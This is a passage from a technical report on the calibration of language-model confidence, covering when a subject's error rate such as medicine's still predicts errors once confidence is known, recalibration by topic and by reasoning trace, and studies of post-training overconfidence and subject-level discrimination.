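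average gap between score and accuracy within groups ≤ 4 × √(excess loss / κ).

For a single group that makes up a share p of the population, the limit is 2 × √(excess loss / (p × κ)), so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. With an excess squared error of 0.01, the limit is 0.28 for a domain with half the questions and 0.63 for one with a tenth.

The reason is easiest to see with squared error, where the excess is the average squared distance between the score and the ideal score. Take all the medical answers with a score of 0.9. The ideal score is right on average within this set, so the actual accuracy can differ from 0.9 only as much as the ideal scores do, on average. The average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance. Case B comes very close to this limit. Its average gap is 0.09, and the square root of its excess error, 0.0082, is 0.0906.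 (The factor of 4 in the theorem leaves room for other losses and for a related measure of how much the group still predicts.)

Liu and colleagues also split the excess squared error into three parts. The first is the distance between the trained score and the best score of its type, which shrinks with more data. The second is the distance between that best score and the best use of all the features, which is small if the predictor is flexible. The third is the variation between groups that the features don't reveal, which is close to zero when the groups are question subjects, because the text reveals the subject. In their experiments on income data, the gap between racial groups shrank towards zero as they added training examples and grew when they removed features.

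This guarantees little about a chat model's confidence that its own answers are right. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, minimises the loss on the next token in a document. That token matches the right answer when a document gives an exam question and then its correct letter, but not when a document repeats a popular myth about medicines. Later stages of training usually apply no proper loss to the model's confidence, so nothing keeps its excess error small.

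### Evidence from classifiers and from language models

In the setting the theorem describes, the guarantee seems to hold. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to measure how much they reduced the calibration error of the worst group. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On tabular data, models that were calibrated overall gained almost nothing. For a simple neural network on a medical care dataset, the worst group's error was 0.086 before correction and 0.076 or 0.104 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. For Naive Bayes, a crude method that was badly calibrated overall, the error fell from 0.287 to 0.104 with the better algorithm.

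Correction helped more on text. DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on online comments, had a worst-group calibration error of 0.060. One multicalibration algorithm cut it to 0.043, but ordinary recalibration, which ignored the groups, cut it to 0.032, so most of the problem was miscalibration that the groups shared. On Amazon reviews, multicalibration cut a different network's worst-group calibration error from 0.094 to 0.047, while ordinary recalibration cut it only to 0.078. But the multicalibrated version was about two percentage points less accurate.

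The largest of these models had 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and each was trained on the outcome it predicted. A chat model differs in both respects. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ask why a language model might be calibrated about free-form answers when nobody trained it to be. They measure confidence by how often the model's sampled answers agree in meaning. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions and gets 60% right. It could lower its loss on text by giving less probability to its most likely answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements.

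They prove that calibration of this kind is equivalent to having no such improvement left. The rest of the argument, which is partly conjecture, assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this one is easy when the model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. The results fit this argument. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, only base models (those that have had pretraining alone) answering in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step were not, presumably because they can't predict their answer before they have done the reasoning.

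The researchers note in a footnote that calibration on a particular set of questions requires that no easy improvement remains on that set. They think this is plausible if the set makes up a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. By the same reasoning, a base model is more likely to be calibrated on medicine as a whole, which makes up a lot of that text, than on interactions between two rarely prescribed drugs.

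*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) builds a separate predictor of a model's reliability and aims for multicalibration directly, instead of relying on calibration to arise by itself. It also cites a partial converse of Liu and colleagues' theorem: multicalibration on a small, well-chosen collection of groups gives a predictor close to the ideal one.

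### What the question alone reveals

A model can have information about whether it is likely to answer correctly before it produces an answer. If a drug's name appeared in thousands of its training documents, the model is more likely to know the drug's interactions than if the name appeared in two, and this difference could affect its internal states as soon as it processes the question. Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can learn to predict whether they know the answer to a question. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates how hard a question is for a model from its internal states, without generating any output.

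Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained question-only probes on trivia and compared them with classifiers given only a numerical summary of the question's text and the model's record of right and wrong answers. Such a classifier is in effect a finely divided table of error rates. It did slightly better than the probe on further trivia, but on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, the probe beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.22 AUROC. So the model's internal state holds information about its own knowledge that a table of past errors doesn't, and 160 examples were enough to find it fairly well. The probe was close to useless on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A signal can therefore reflect difficulty well across factual subjects and miss it in a subject that needs calculation.

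*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) objects that some work on predicting false answers overstates models' self-knowledge, because the predictors partly rely on features of the question. That criticism is fair if the aim is to show that a model knows what it knows. For the drug question, however, relying on those features is useful. If a confidence signal falls on medical questions only because they are medical, and falls by the right amount, the 34% is redundant.

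### A hard question or a wrong answer

Two signals may predict errors equally well for different reasons. One may track how hard a question is, and the other whether a particular answer is wrong. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets nine answers right on the first question, where every answer scores 1, and one right on the second, where every answer scores 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

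They then measured both abilities in five models on hard mathematics and science questions, using four scores based on token probabilities. In every model, every score was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at identifying right answers to the same question. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, identifying right answers to the same question was near chance. Information about difficulty also appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. To save computation, the researchers therefore used certainty in the opening tokens to set how many answers to sample, and certainty in the closing tokens to weight the votes. This reached 79.54% accuracy with less than a fifth of the tokens used by a plain majority vote over 256 answers, which reached 78.71%.

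Stated confidence seems to do better on particular attempts. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which covers nine benchmarks and four models, it separated right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 among questions of equal difficulty. The two results are compatible because a model may know more about one question than about another with the same difficulty score. Comparing answers to the same question removes that difference.

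*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found information about both question difficulty and the correctness of particular answers in a 2.6-billion-parameter model. A probe that read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles predicted whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a further 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe, so much of what the probe detects may be difficulty. But when the model had given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. That result comes from 73 pairs and one small model, and the same test on mathematical problems was inconclusive.

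A domain's error rate is a fact about its questions, so a confidence signal must distinguish hard questions from easy ones to account for it. GPT-OSS-20B's certainty barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones to the same question, but it might still make the 34% error rate redundant. Besides ranking questions by difficulty, the signal must fall by the right amount on harder ones, and several things can prevent this.

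### What post-training changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good replies, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated, whatever the style of answer. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning led to overconfidence on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, regardless of the training examples used.

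Several causes probably combine to make models overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. The chat format also contributes. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence improved calibration by up to 26%, with no retraining.

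Post-training may also distort confidence signals based on repeated sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to draw random samples from a given distribution and measured the error as a distance from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Instruction tuning raised the average error by 0.15 in a Llama model, 0.26 in a Mistral model and 0.34 in a Qwen model. The Mistral model had no RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause. If post-training makes a model repeat its most common answer more often than its uncertainty warrants, this could help explain why agreement was so much higher than accuracy in Kousar and colleagues' dosing test.

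If post-training only inflates each confidence level, equally in every domain, the 34% medical error rate stays redundant. It can stop being redundant if post-training moves confidence more in one domain than in another, or gives the same confidence to answers that used to have different confidence. For example, if post-training pushed both levels in case A up to 0.97, medical answers at 0.97 would be right 66% of the time and history answers 84% of the time.

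Recalibration can correct inflated confidence. *BAS* (2026) reports that stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, typically had a calibration error of 60 to 90 percentage points, and that a correction fitted to held-out questions reduced it to low single digits. But such a correction relabels each confidence level, so it can't separate answers that have the same stated confidence.

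### Questions unlike the training data

Low excess error on one population of questions is weak evidence of low excess error on another. Languages allow a clear test, because translators can put the same exam into each. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA3 had a calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in other languages. The gap seems to depend on the training data. It was 1.6 percentage points for Qwen3, whose pretraining covered 119 languages, and 5.5 for the earlier Qwen2.5, whose pretraining covered 29.

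Any model can detect that a question is in Swahili, but the confidence signal poorly reflected that information. For most languages other than English, the researchers got better-calibrated confidence from layers shortly before the last one than from the last layer. The information needed for a better signal was apparently present inside the model but lost before the output. Confidence on medical questions might be poorly calibrated for the same reason if patients phrase them very differently from the exams and textbooks in the training data, though the study doesn't test that.

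### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in the eleven models they tested. Five of their tests came from existing question sets, which differ in topic and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, they built a sixth test, LifeEval. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability.

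When the prediction had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. Accuracy rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while confidence rose by only 46.

The overconfidence of the five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, grew by an average of 0.17 points for each point of added difficulty, compared with 0.73 for the six others. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, which means that its confidence barely responded to difficulty. Some of the better results may reflect memory, since 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses showed strong evidence that it had seen the life tables. But the effect remained among the responses without any such evidence.

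Difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model, so a subject's reputation can mislead a user about a model's accuracy. On the law school logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time and stated 86% confidence, while OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time and stated 82%.

Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds less than accuracy does to changes in difficulty. This produces a hard-easy effect, with confidence too high in hard domains and too low in easy ones, even without a general tendency to overclaim. Case B shows the effect although it is calibrated overall, because its mean confidence is the same in medicine and history while its accuracy differs.

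A high error rate is therefore a warning sign even for a user who can't measure the model's mean confidence. Let β be the fraction of the difference in accuracy between domains that shows up in the model's confidence. For a model that is calibrated overall,

confidence gap in a domain = (1 − β) × (overall accuracy − accuracy in the domain).

The gap in medicine is zero in case A, where β is 1, and the full 0.09 in case B, where β is 0. LifeEval suggests that real models usually fall somewhere in between. If its average values of β carried over to medicine, the gap would be about 0.015 for the reasoning models and 0.066 for the others. They may well not carry over, because guessing ages at death is an unusual task and all eleven models date from 2025 or earlier. But the gap is positive whenever β is below 1, as it was on average for both groups of models.

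The error rate is informative here mainly in comparison with the same model's error rates elsewhere, because the accuracy at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence differs from test to test. A straight line between LifeEval's hardest and easiest questions puts that point at about 66% accuracy, so an error rate of 34% would predict no gap between confidence and accuracy. But on true-or-false trivia, Llama 3.1 8B was right 69% of the time and stated 86% confidence.

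There are also exceptions to the rule. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and found that they could identify the hardest tasks, but that their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success on the rest. Confidence that behaved this way might be about right in an extremely hard domain and too high in a moderately hard one. LLaMA3 was instead underconfident in languages other than English, where it made the most mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 61% in English to an average of 41% in the other languages, and its confidence fell even further.

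## Tests of whether the domain still predicts errors once confidence is known

One way to test whether the domain still matters once the confidence is known is to compare accuracy across domains among answers with the same confidence level, but this soon leaves too few answers in each group. A test that needs fewer graded answers fits two corrections to half of them, one using only the confidence signal and one using both the signal and the domain, and compares their Brier scores on the other half. If the domain adds no information about accuracy beyond the signal, the second correction gains nothing. Otherwise, its gain estimates the value of knowing the domain, which is the variance calculated earlier for cases A and B.

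### Good calibration overall, worse calibration by subject

Averaging over subjects can hide calibration errors in real models. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, on MMLU, whose questions come from 57 subjects. They used the probability the model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. The model's calibration error was lower on all the subjects together than on most of them separately. In one group of five subjects, the combined calibration error was 0.02, but the error for virology, the worst of the five, was 250% higher, or about 0.07. They attribute the lower combined error to overconfidence in some subjects canceling underconfidence in others.

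Chance could produce much of this pattern. If a subject has 200 questions, spread evenly over ten bins and over confidences from 0.25 to 1, each bin holds only 20 answers. Accuracy among 20 answers varies a lot by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated signal would typically show a calibration error of about 0.075. Pooling several subjects averages this noise away, so the pooled error would look smaller even if every subject were equally well calibrated. Li and colleagues accept that small subjects make the curves jagged, but report that the pattern also appeared on XNLI, which tests reasoning about pairs of sentences and has larger samples.

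Li and colleagues' recalibrator gives better evidence, because it can succeed only if subjects differ in a consistent way. It outputs a precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers above each confidence threshold. The accuracy between two thresholds can be found by subtraction. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.8 and 90 of them are right, while 60 have a confidence above 0.9 and 57 of those are right. Then 33 of the 40 answers in between are right, or 82.5%. Li and colleagues trained the recalibrator on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects with known answers and tested it on 2,000 new mixtures.

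A single slope correction fitted to all the subjects removed only about 9% of LLaMA 65B's average calibration error. The recalibrator, which could infer the subjects from ungraded questions, removed about a third and beat the raw confidence on 84% of the mixtures. So the subject still helped predict LLaMA 65B's errors once its confidence was known. The subject mattered less for Google's PaLM 2 Large, whose raw confidence was better than the recalibrator's on 38% of the mixtures. But the MMLU mixtures were new blends of the same 57 subjects, so these results don't show what would happen with an unfamiliar subject.

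Li and colleagues also tried to find, for each mixture, a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of PaLM 2 Large's answers were right. One threshold for all subjects achieved this on 64% of the mixtures, and the recalibrator's thresholds did so on 85%. But they had trained the recalibrator with a penalty five times as large for overestimating accuracy as for underestimating it, so its thresholds were cautious and rejected more right answers. With equal penalties, its success rate was 68%. Most of the advantage therefore came from caution, which a user could also get by raising the single threshold. The 85% is not strong evidence that users should take the subject into account.

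### Errors that subject labels miss

Anyone can tell a question's subject from its text, so if nothing in the text helps to predict errors once the confidence is known, the subject can't help either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested whether anything in the text helps, using twelve base models from four families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave its preferred answer. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each question and trained a small network to rearrange these states so that questions with similar errors in confidence ended up close together. Within each neighbourhood, they averaged the difference between outcome and confidence to estimate the error there. A training penalty kept the neighbourhoods from becoming too small, because an average over one question would only reflect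 whether that answer happened to be right. On held-out questions, they marked every neighbourhood where the estimated error was more than 0.05 in either direction.

Their main measure, called the hidden gap here, is the calibration error in either the overconfident or the underconfident regions, whichever is worse, minus the calibration error over the whole test. A model that is equally overconfident everywhere has a hidden gap of zero, however large its overconfidence. The table shows the range within each family for three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MedMCQA consists of multiple-choice medical questions.

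| Family (three models each) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 to 0.074 | 0.013 to 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.010 to 0.081 | 0.026 to 0.051 | 0.046 to 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.038 to 0.124 | 0.005 to 0.029 | 0.064 to 0.084 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.002 to 0.026 | 0.005 to 0.110 | 0.002 to 0.004 |

The fourth benchmark, HH-RLHF, records which of two replies people preferred, so its signal is the probability that the first reply wins. Across all four benchmarks, 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark had a hidden gap of at least 0.06. Seven of those were on HH-RLHF, and the other 11 were among the 36 combinations on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B had no hidden gap above 0.020 on any benchmark. The 0.110 in the Gemma row is for the 1B model and comes from 0.7% of the test questions, fewer than ten, so it may be due to chance.

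The regions are usually much larger than that. Among the 18 combinations, the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average. In medicine, about 40% of the questions fell in the worse region for each of the Llama models. A single correction based on the medical error rate would leave those models noticeably miscalibrated on a large share of medical questions. For Qwen3 and Gemma 3, one medical correction would probably be enough, because the search found almost no differences within medicine. These differences don't show whether such a correction is needed, because they leave out miscalibration that all medical questions share.

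A search for regions with large errors will find some even in noise. To measure this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the right and wrong labels in the training data for six combinations of model and dataset, repeated the procedure 20 times for each, and evaluated the regions on real test labels. For Llama 3.2 1B on MedMCQA, the hidden gap was 0.084 with real labels and zero with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, it was 0.124 with real labels and 0.025 with shuffled ones. Among the larger gaps, the least convincing was for Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, at 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones, so nearly half of it could come from the search. They chose these six combinations because each had already shown moderate or strong differences between regions.

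For Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro, both the overconfident and the underconfident regions contained a mix of questions from different subjects. A user with a complete table of error rates by subject would still miss some of the predictable errors. The predictable errors are evidence against the claim that a confidence signal contains everything the question reveals about the chance of error. But they don't support using the subject, which may be a poor guide to where they are.

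### Correcting confidence one topic at a time

In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models. They corrected a model's confidence score wherever its answers on a topic were right more or less often than the score implied, without changing the model itself. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, by Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, extends their method and gives the most direct test of whether topics still matter once confidence is known.

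The procedure needs a set of graded answers, a starting score rounded to a limited number of levels, and a list of groups, which may overlap.

1. For each combination of a group and a score level, compute the accuracy of the answers there.
2. Calculate how much a correction would be worth. This is the combination's share of all answers multiplied by the squared difference between its score and its accuracy.
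3. Take the combination with the highest value and replace its score with its accuracy.
4. Recalculate, and repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen tolerance, which is looser for smaller groups.

In case B, a quarter of all answers are medical answers at 0.6 confidence, and only half of those are right. Correcting their confidence lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025, and correcting the history answers at 0.6 lowers it by the same amount. At 0.9, the correction for each domain lowers it by 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0016. With a tight enough tolerance, the procedure corrects both domains at 0.6 and then both at 0.9, so the score falls by 0.0082 in total, which is the value of knowing the domain.

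Adding more groups usually helps, but the order of the corrections can make the result worse. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of answer, which are right 100%, 0% and 60% of the time and have scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the procedure corrects their scores to 1 and 0 and leaves the third at 0.2. If we add a group that contains every answer, the most valuable correction raises both kinds at 0.2 to their average accuracy of 0.8. All three kinds then have the same score, the error in each group is within the tolerance the researchers chose, and the procedure stops. The final scores are worse than without the extra group, because they no longer distinguish answers that are always right from answers that are always wrong.

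#### The experiment

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. It reasoned step by step before each answer and got 83% right on MMLU, 75% on MMLU-Pro, 62% on TriviaQA, and 21% on PopQA. The last two are sets of short factual questions. The researchers measured confidence with a version of P(True), which is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". These probabilities came from a separate prompt that left out the model's reasoning.

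The topics came from software that sorts questions by similarity of meaning, rather than from the benchmarks' subject labels. It produced 27 to 42 overlapping topics for each benchmark. On MMLU, these roughly matched the official subjects. For instance, the chemistry topic contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college ones.

They also formed groups from the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while it works towards an answer. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, was given only the trace, not the question or the correct answer, and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether the trace expressed uncertainty, treated at least two answers as plausible, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently.

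The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions. The second row, calculated from the accuracies above, is the score a user would get by using the model's average accuracy on that benchmark as the confidence for every answer. The pooled correction replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of all answers at that confidence level, whatever the topic.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
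|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Average accuracy for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Pooled | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning trace | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning trace | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Once the score is known, the topic still predicts errors on all four benchmarks. Adding the topic to the pooled correction yields a gain ranging from 0.010 on MMLU to 0.034 on PopQA, compared with 0.0082 in case B. By the variance formula, accuracy within a topic typically differs from the pooled figure by about 0.10 on MMLU and 0.18 on PopQA. The researchers also measured the mean squared calibration error within each topic after the pooled correction, which was 0.011 on MMLU and 0.041 on PopQA. As expected, these figures are close to the gains in the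 table.

However, the confidence signal in this test was weak. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the pooled correction beats the benchmark's average accuracy by only 0.002. The score hardly separates right answers from wrong ones on these benchmarks, so it is close to the constant signal discussed earlier. The result shows that the topic still helps predict errors when the signal is poor, but it doesn't show that the same holds for a good signal.

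#### What the reasoning trace adds

Correcting the confidence score using only ten facts about the reasoning trace works better than correcting it using only the topic on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. Adding the topic afterwards lowers the Brier score by at most 0.0025. On MMLU the reduction is 0.0003, so the topic of an MMLU question is almost redundant for a user who already has the score and those ten facts.

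On PopQA, by contrast, the topic alone does better than the trace alone, and adding the topic to the trace lowers the Brier score by another 0.016, about twice the improvement from the domain in case B. One likely reason is that some topics are much easier for the model in ways that don't show in its reasoning. After the pooled correction, the worst topic had an average squared error of 0.436, so the score and the accuracy were typically about 0.66 apart. The model is probably usually right on this topic, because it gets only 21% of PopQA right overall and most corrected scores are therefore low. Correcting by trace cut the error in the worst topic to 0.192, and correcting by topic cut it to 0.090.

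The same researchers repeated the comparison with a different multicalibration algorithm, which fits a straight line within each combination instead of a single value. The topic again added almost nothing to the trace on the first three benchmarks and 0.016 on PopQA.

Facts about the reasoning make the topic redundant only if the other model records them accurately. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B in place of Gemma 4 31B, correcting by trace was no better than correcting by topic on MMLU, and the topic then added 0.003 on MMLU and 0.008 on MMLU-Pro.

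#### Errors that cancel within a topic

A topic can be well calibrated and still contain two kinds of answer that need opposite corrections. After correcting the MMLU confidence scores by topic, the researchers examined the 87 computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so a user who knew the topic would see no reason to adjust the confidence scores.

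In 34 of the 87 traces, the model treated more than one answer as plausible. It got 17 of these right (50.0%), with an average confidence of 75.6%. It got 48 of the other 53 right (90.6%), with an average confidence of 76.4%. A user who saw only the confidence and the topic would trust both groups of answers equally, although the error rate was about five times as high in the first group.

A gap of 40 points between groups of 34 and 53 answers is too large to be chance. But the researchers could choose among many topics, score levels and features for their illustration, so the gap is probably larger than most. A more systematic result from six MMLU topics points the same way. Among answers with an initial score above 0.9, the pooled correction gave too much confidence to answers whose traces expressed uncertainty and too little to the rest. Because the error runs in the same direction in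 every topic, a correction for expressed uncertainty also improves calibration within topics. Correcting by trace, without using the topics, cut the error in the worst MMLU topic from 0.061 to 0.029.

For the drug question, this suggests checking whether the model wavered between two answers before it said yes. That may be more informative than the 34%, and it may also explain part of the 34% if the model expresses doubt more often in its medical traces.

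#### Moving a correction to another benchmark

A benchmark is also a kind of domain, with its own subject matter and format. The researchers fitted each correction on one benchmark and applied it to the others. The pooled correction from MMLU-Pro worked nearly as well on MMLU as MMLU's own, with a Brier score of 0.142 compared with 0.137. The pooled correction from PopQA gave a Brier score of 0.439 on MMLU, much worse than the 0.233 without correction.

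The PopQA correction typically assigns MMLU answers a confidence about 0.55 away from their accuracy at the same True/False score. Accuracy on the two benchmarks differs by 0.62, so the score reflects very little of the difference in difficulty. Anyone using this score therefore has to know which kind of question the model is answering.

Corrections based on the trace transferred better than those based on topic, but they still worked less well on a different benchmark. A trace correction from PopQA gave 0.240 on MMLU, against 0.113 for MMLU's own. The researchers suggest that the trace transfers better because questions such as whether the model expressed doubt mean the same thing across benchmarks, while one benchmark's topics may not fit another's questions. A topic correction from MMLU gave worse results on PopQA than no correction, at 0.468 against 0.382. So a table of corrections by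 medical topic from an exam-style test may be worse than no correction when users ask questions in another form.

### Discrimination differs by subject, which settles less than it seems

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, compared subjects across far more models. He gave 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each, in six subject groups of 250, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 without step-by-step reasoning. He then measured the AUROC of stated confidence within each group.

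Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied and professional questions, which include law, medicine and accounting, with an average AUROC of 0.750. It did worst on natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). Factual recall, social questions and the humanities were in between and could not be reliably ranked against each other. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group came first every time.

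The applied group also had the lowest average accuracy, 82.8%, compared with 92.2% for the humanities. Within models, a group's accuracy had almost no correlation with its AUROC (0.01), so a high error rate in a subject is not evidence that confidence ranks answers poorly there.

None of this shows whether a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to the same accuracy in each group. In case A, the signal is calibrated in both domains, yet its AUROC is 0.61 in medicine and 0.68 in history, because the model gives most medical answers the same confidence. In case B, the AUROC in medicine is also 0.68, but the confidence is too high by 0.08 or 0.10, so a user can't read it as the probability that an answer is correct. Cacioli says explicitly that he measures discrimination, not calibration.

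If confidence is calibrated and takes more than one value, answers with higher confidence are right more often, so its AUROC must be above 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions but 0.485 (95% interval 0.470 to 0.497) on natural science. Its confidence about science must therefore be either nearly constant or miscalibrated, which the model's overall AUROC of 0.712 does not reveal.

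#### Why one model's profile is unreliable

Few of the comparisons for a single model are as clear as that one. Strong models make few errors on MMLU, and a reliable AUROC needs enough wrong answers to compare with the right ones. The typical combination of model and subject group had 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. GLM-5's confidence seemed to discriminate unusually well on the humanities, but that estimate depended on three errors. When Cacioli split the questions at random and calculated each model's six-group profile from each half, the typical correlation between the two profiles was only 0.16. So if the atlas shows that a model's confidence discriminates better on the humanities than on science, a user has little reason to expect the same on new questions.

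The shape of a model's profile was unreliable, but its overall AUROC was stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves of the questions. Across the six groups, subjects in the same group were no more alike in discrimination than subjects in different groups, which weakens any claim that "applied" questions have something in common.

The first version of the atlas contained an error that anyone running such a test could repeat. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often gave no readable confidence, and the software filled in 50 for 980 of its 1,500 answers. This made the model's confidence look strange and nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.530. After Cacioli removed the filled-in values, the AUROC on the remaining 518 answers was 0.800. The software had filled in 59% of the values in natural science and 74% in factual recall, so the same error could also make subjects appear to differ in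 calibration when they differ only in how often values are missing.

Results for one kind of confidence signal may not hold for another. Twenty of the models had also taken a separate test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. How well a model's choices tracked correctness did not correlate with the AUROC of its stated confidence on MMLU.

#### Fewer errors without better confidence

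The atlas also shows that a new version of a model can make fewer errors without its confidence improving. Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, and checked how its successor answered them. Google's Gemma 4 31B corrected 82.6% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35.0% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but its average confidence on the rest was 81.2, down from Opus 4.1's 89.1.

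The error rate improved a lot in Gemma and less in Claude, but confidence on the remaining errors improved more in Claude. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs to know about both changes.

### Confidence gaps in medicine and law

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy only in medicine can show how far the confidence signal underestimates the medical error rate. On Kousar and colleagues' dosing questions, GPT-5.6-terra's agreement between runs exceeded its accuracy by 0.39, so a user who treated agreement as confidence would have expected an error rate of about 6% instead of the actual 45%. But this comparison doesn't show that the domain matters, because the same model may be just as overconfident about history.

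The log-odds shift is a sensible default elsewhere but may fail here. Average agreement was so high that the model probably gave the same answer every time on many questions. Agreement on those questions is exactly 1, and no log-odds shift can change a value of 1. To correct agreement as a confidence signal, a user needs to grade some of the unanimous answers and measure their accuracy.

GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence on MetaMedQA's clinical questions must have been within 0.23 of its accuracy, since the gap between the two can't be larger than the calibration error. Steyvers and colleagues reduced that error by training the model on questions from other subjects, so part of it probably had causes that medicine shares with those subjects. The remaining error could be specific to clinical questions, or it could be overconfidence that the training didn't remove in any subject.

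The closest figures for law come from the law school admission puzzles that Michael and colleagues used, where the gap was 0.50 for GPT-4o and −0.15 for o3. The puzzles test deduction and require no knowledge of law, so neither figure is much evidence about a model's confidence on legal questions such as whether a contract is enforceable.

The atlas could give a better estimate for both subjects. Cacioli released all 33 models' answers and stated confidences, along with each question's MMLU subject, so anyone can calculate separate gaps for law and medicine. These estimates would be rough because the 250 questions in the applied group also cover other professions. Adding more models would help only partly, since they all answered the same questions.

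## When whoever judges the answer cannot read the confidence signal

In case A, a confidence of 0.9 makes the 34% error rate redundant, because nine in ten medical answers at that confidence are right. But the person deciding whether to trust an answer often sees only the answer, not the confidence. Even a model rating its own answer may produce a rating that barely reflects its internal confidence signal. The same error rate can therefore be redundant for one judge and useful to another judging the same answer.

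### A user who sees only the answer

A user who reads "yes, they are safe together", with no number beside it, can't tell whether this is one of case A's 200 medical answers at 0.9 or one of the 800 at 0.6. Her best estimate of the probability that it is correct is 0.66 if she knows the model's error rate in medicine, and 0.75 if she knows only that it gets 75% of all 2,000 questions right. Using 0.75 for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.188, using each domain's accuracy gives 0.179, and using the signal gives 0.165. So the domain error rates provide a little over a third of the improvement that the signal would.

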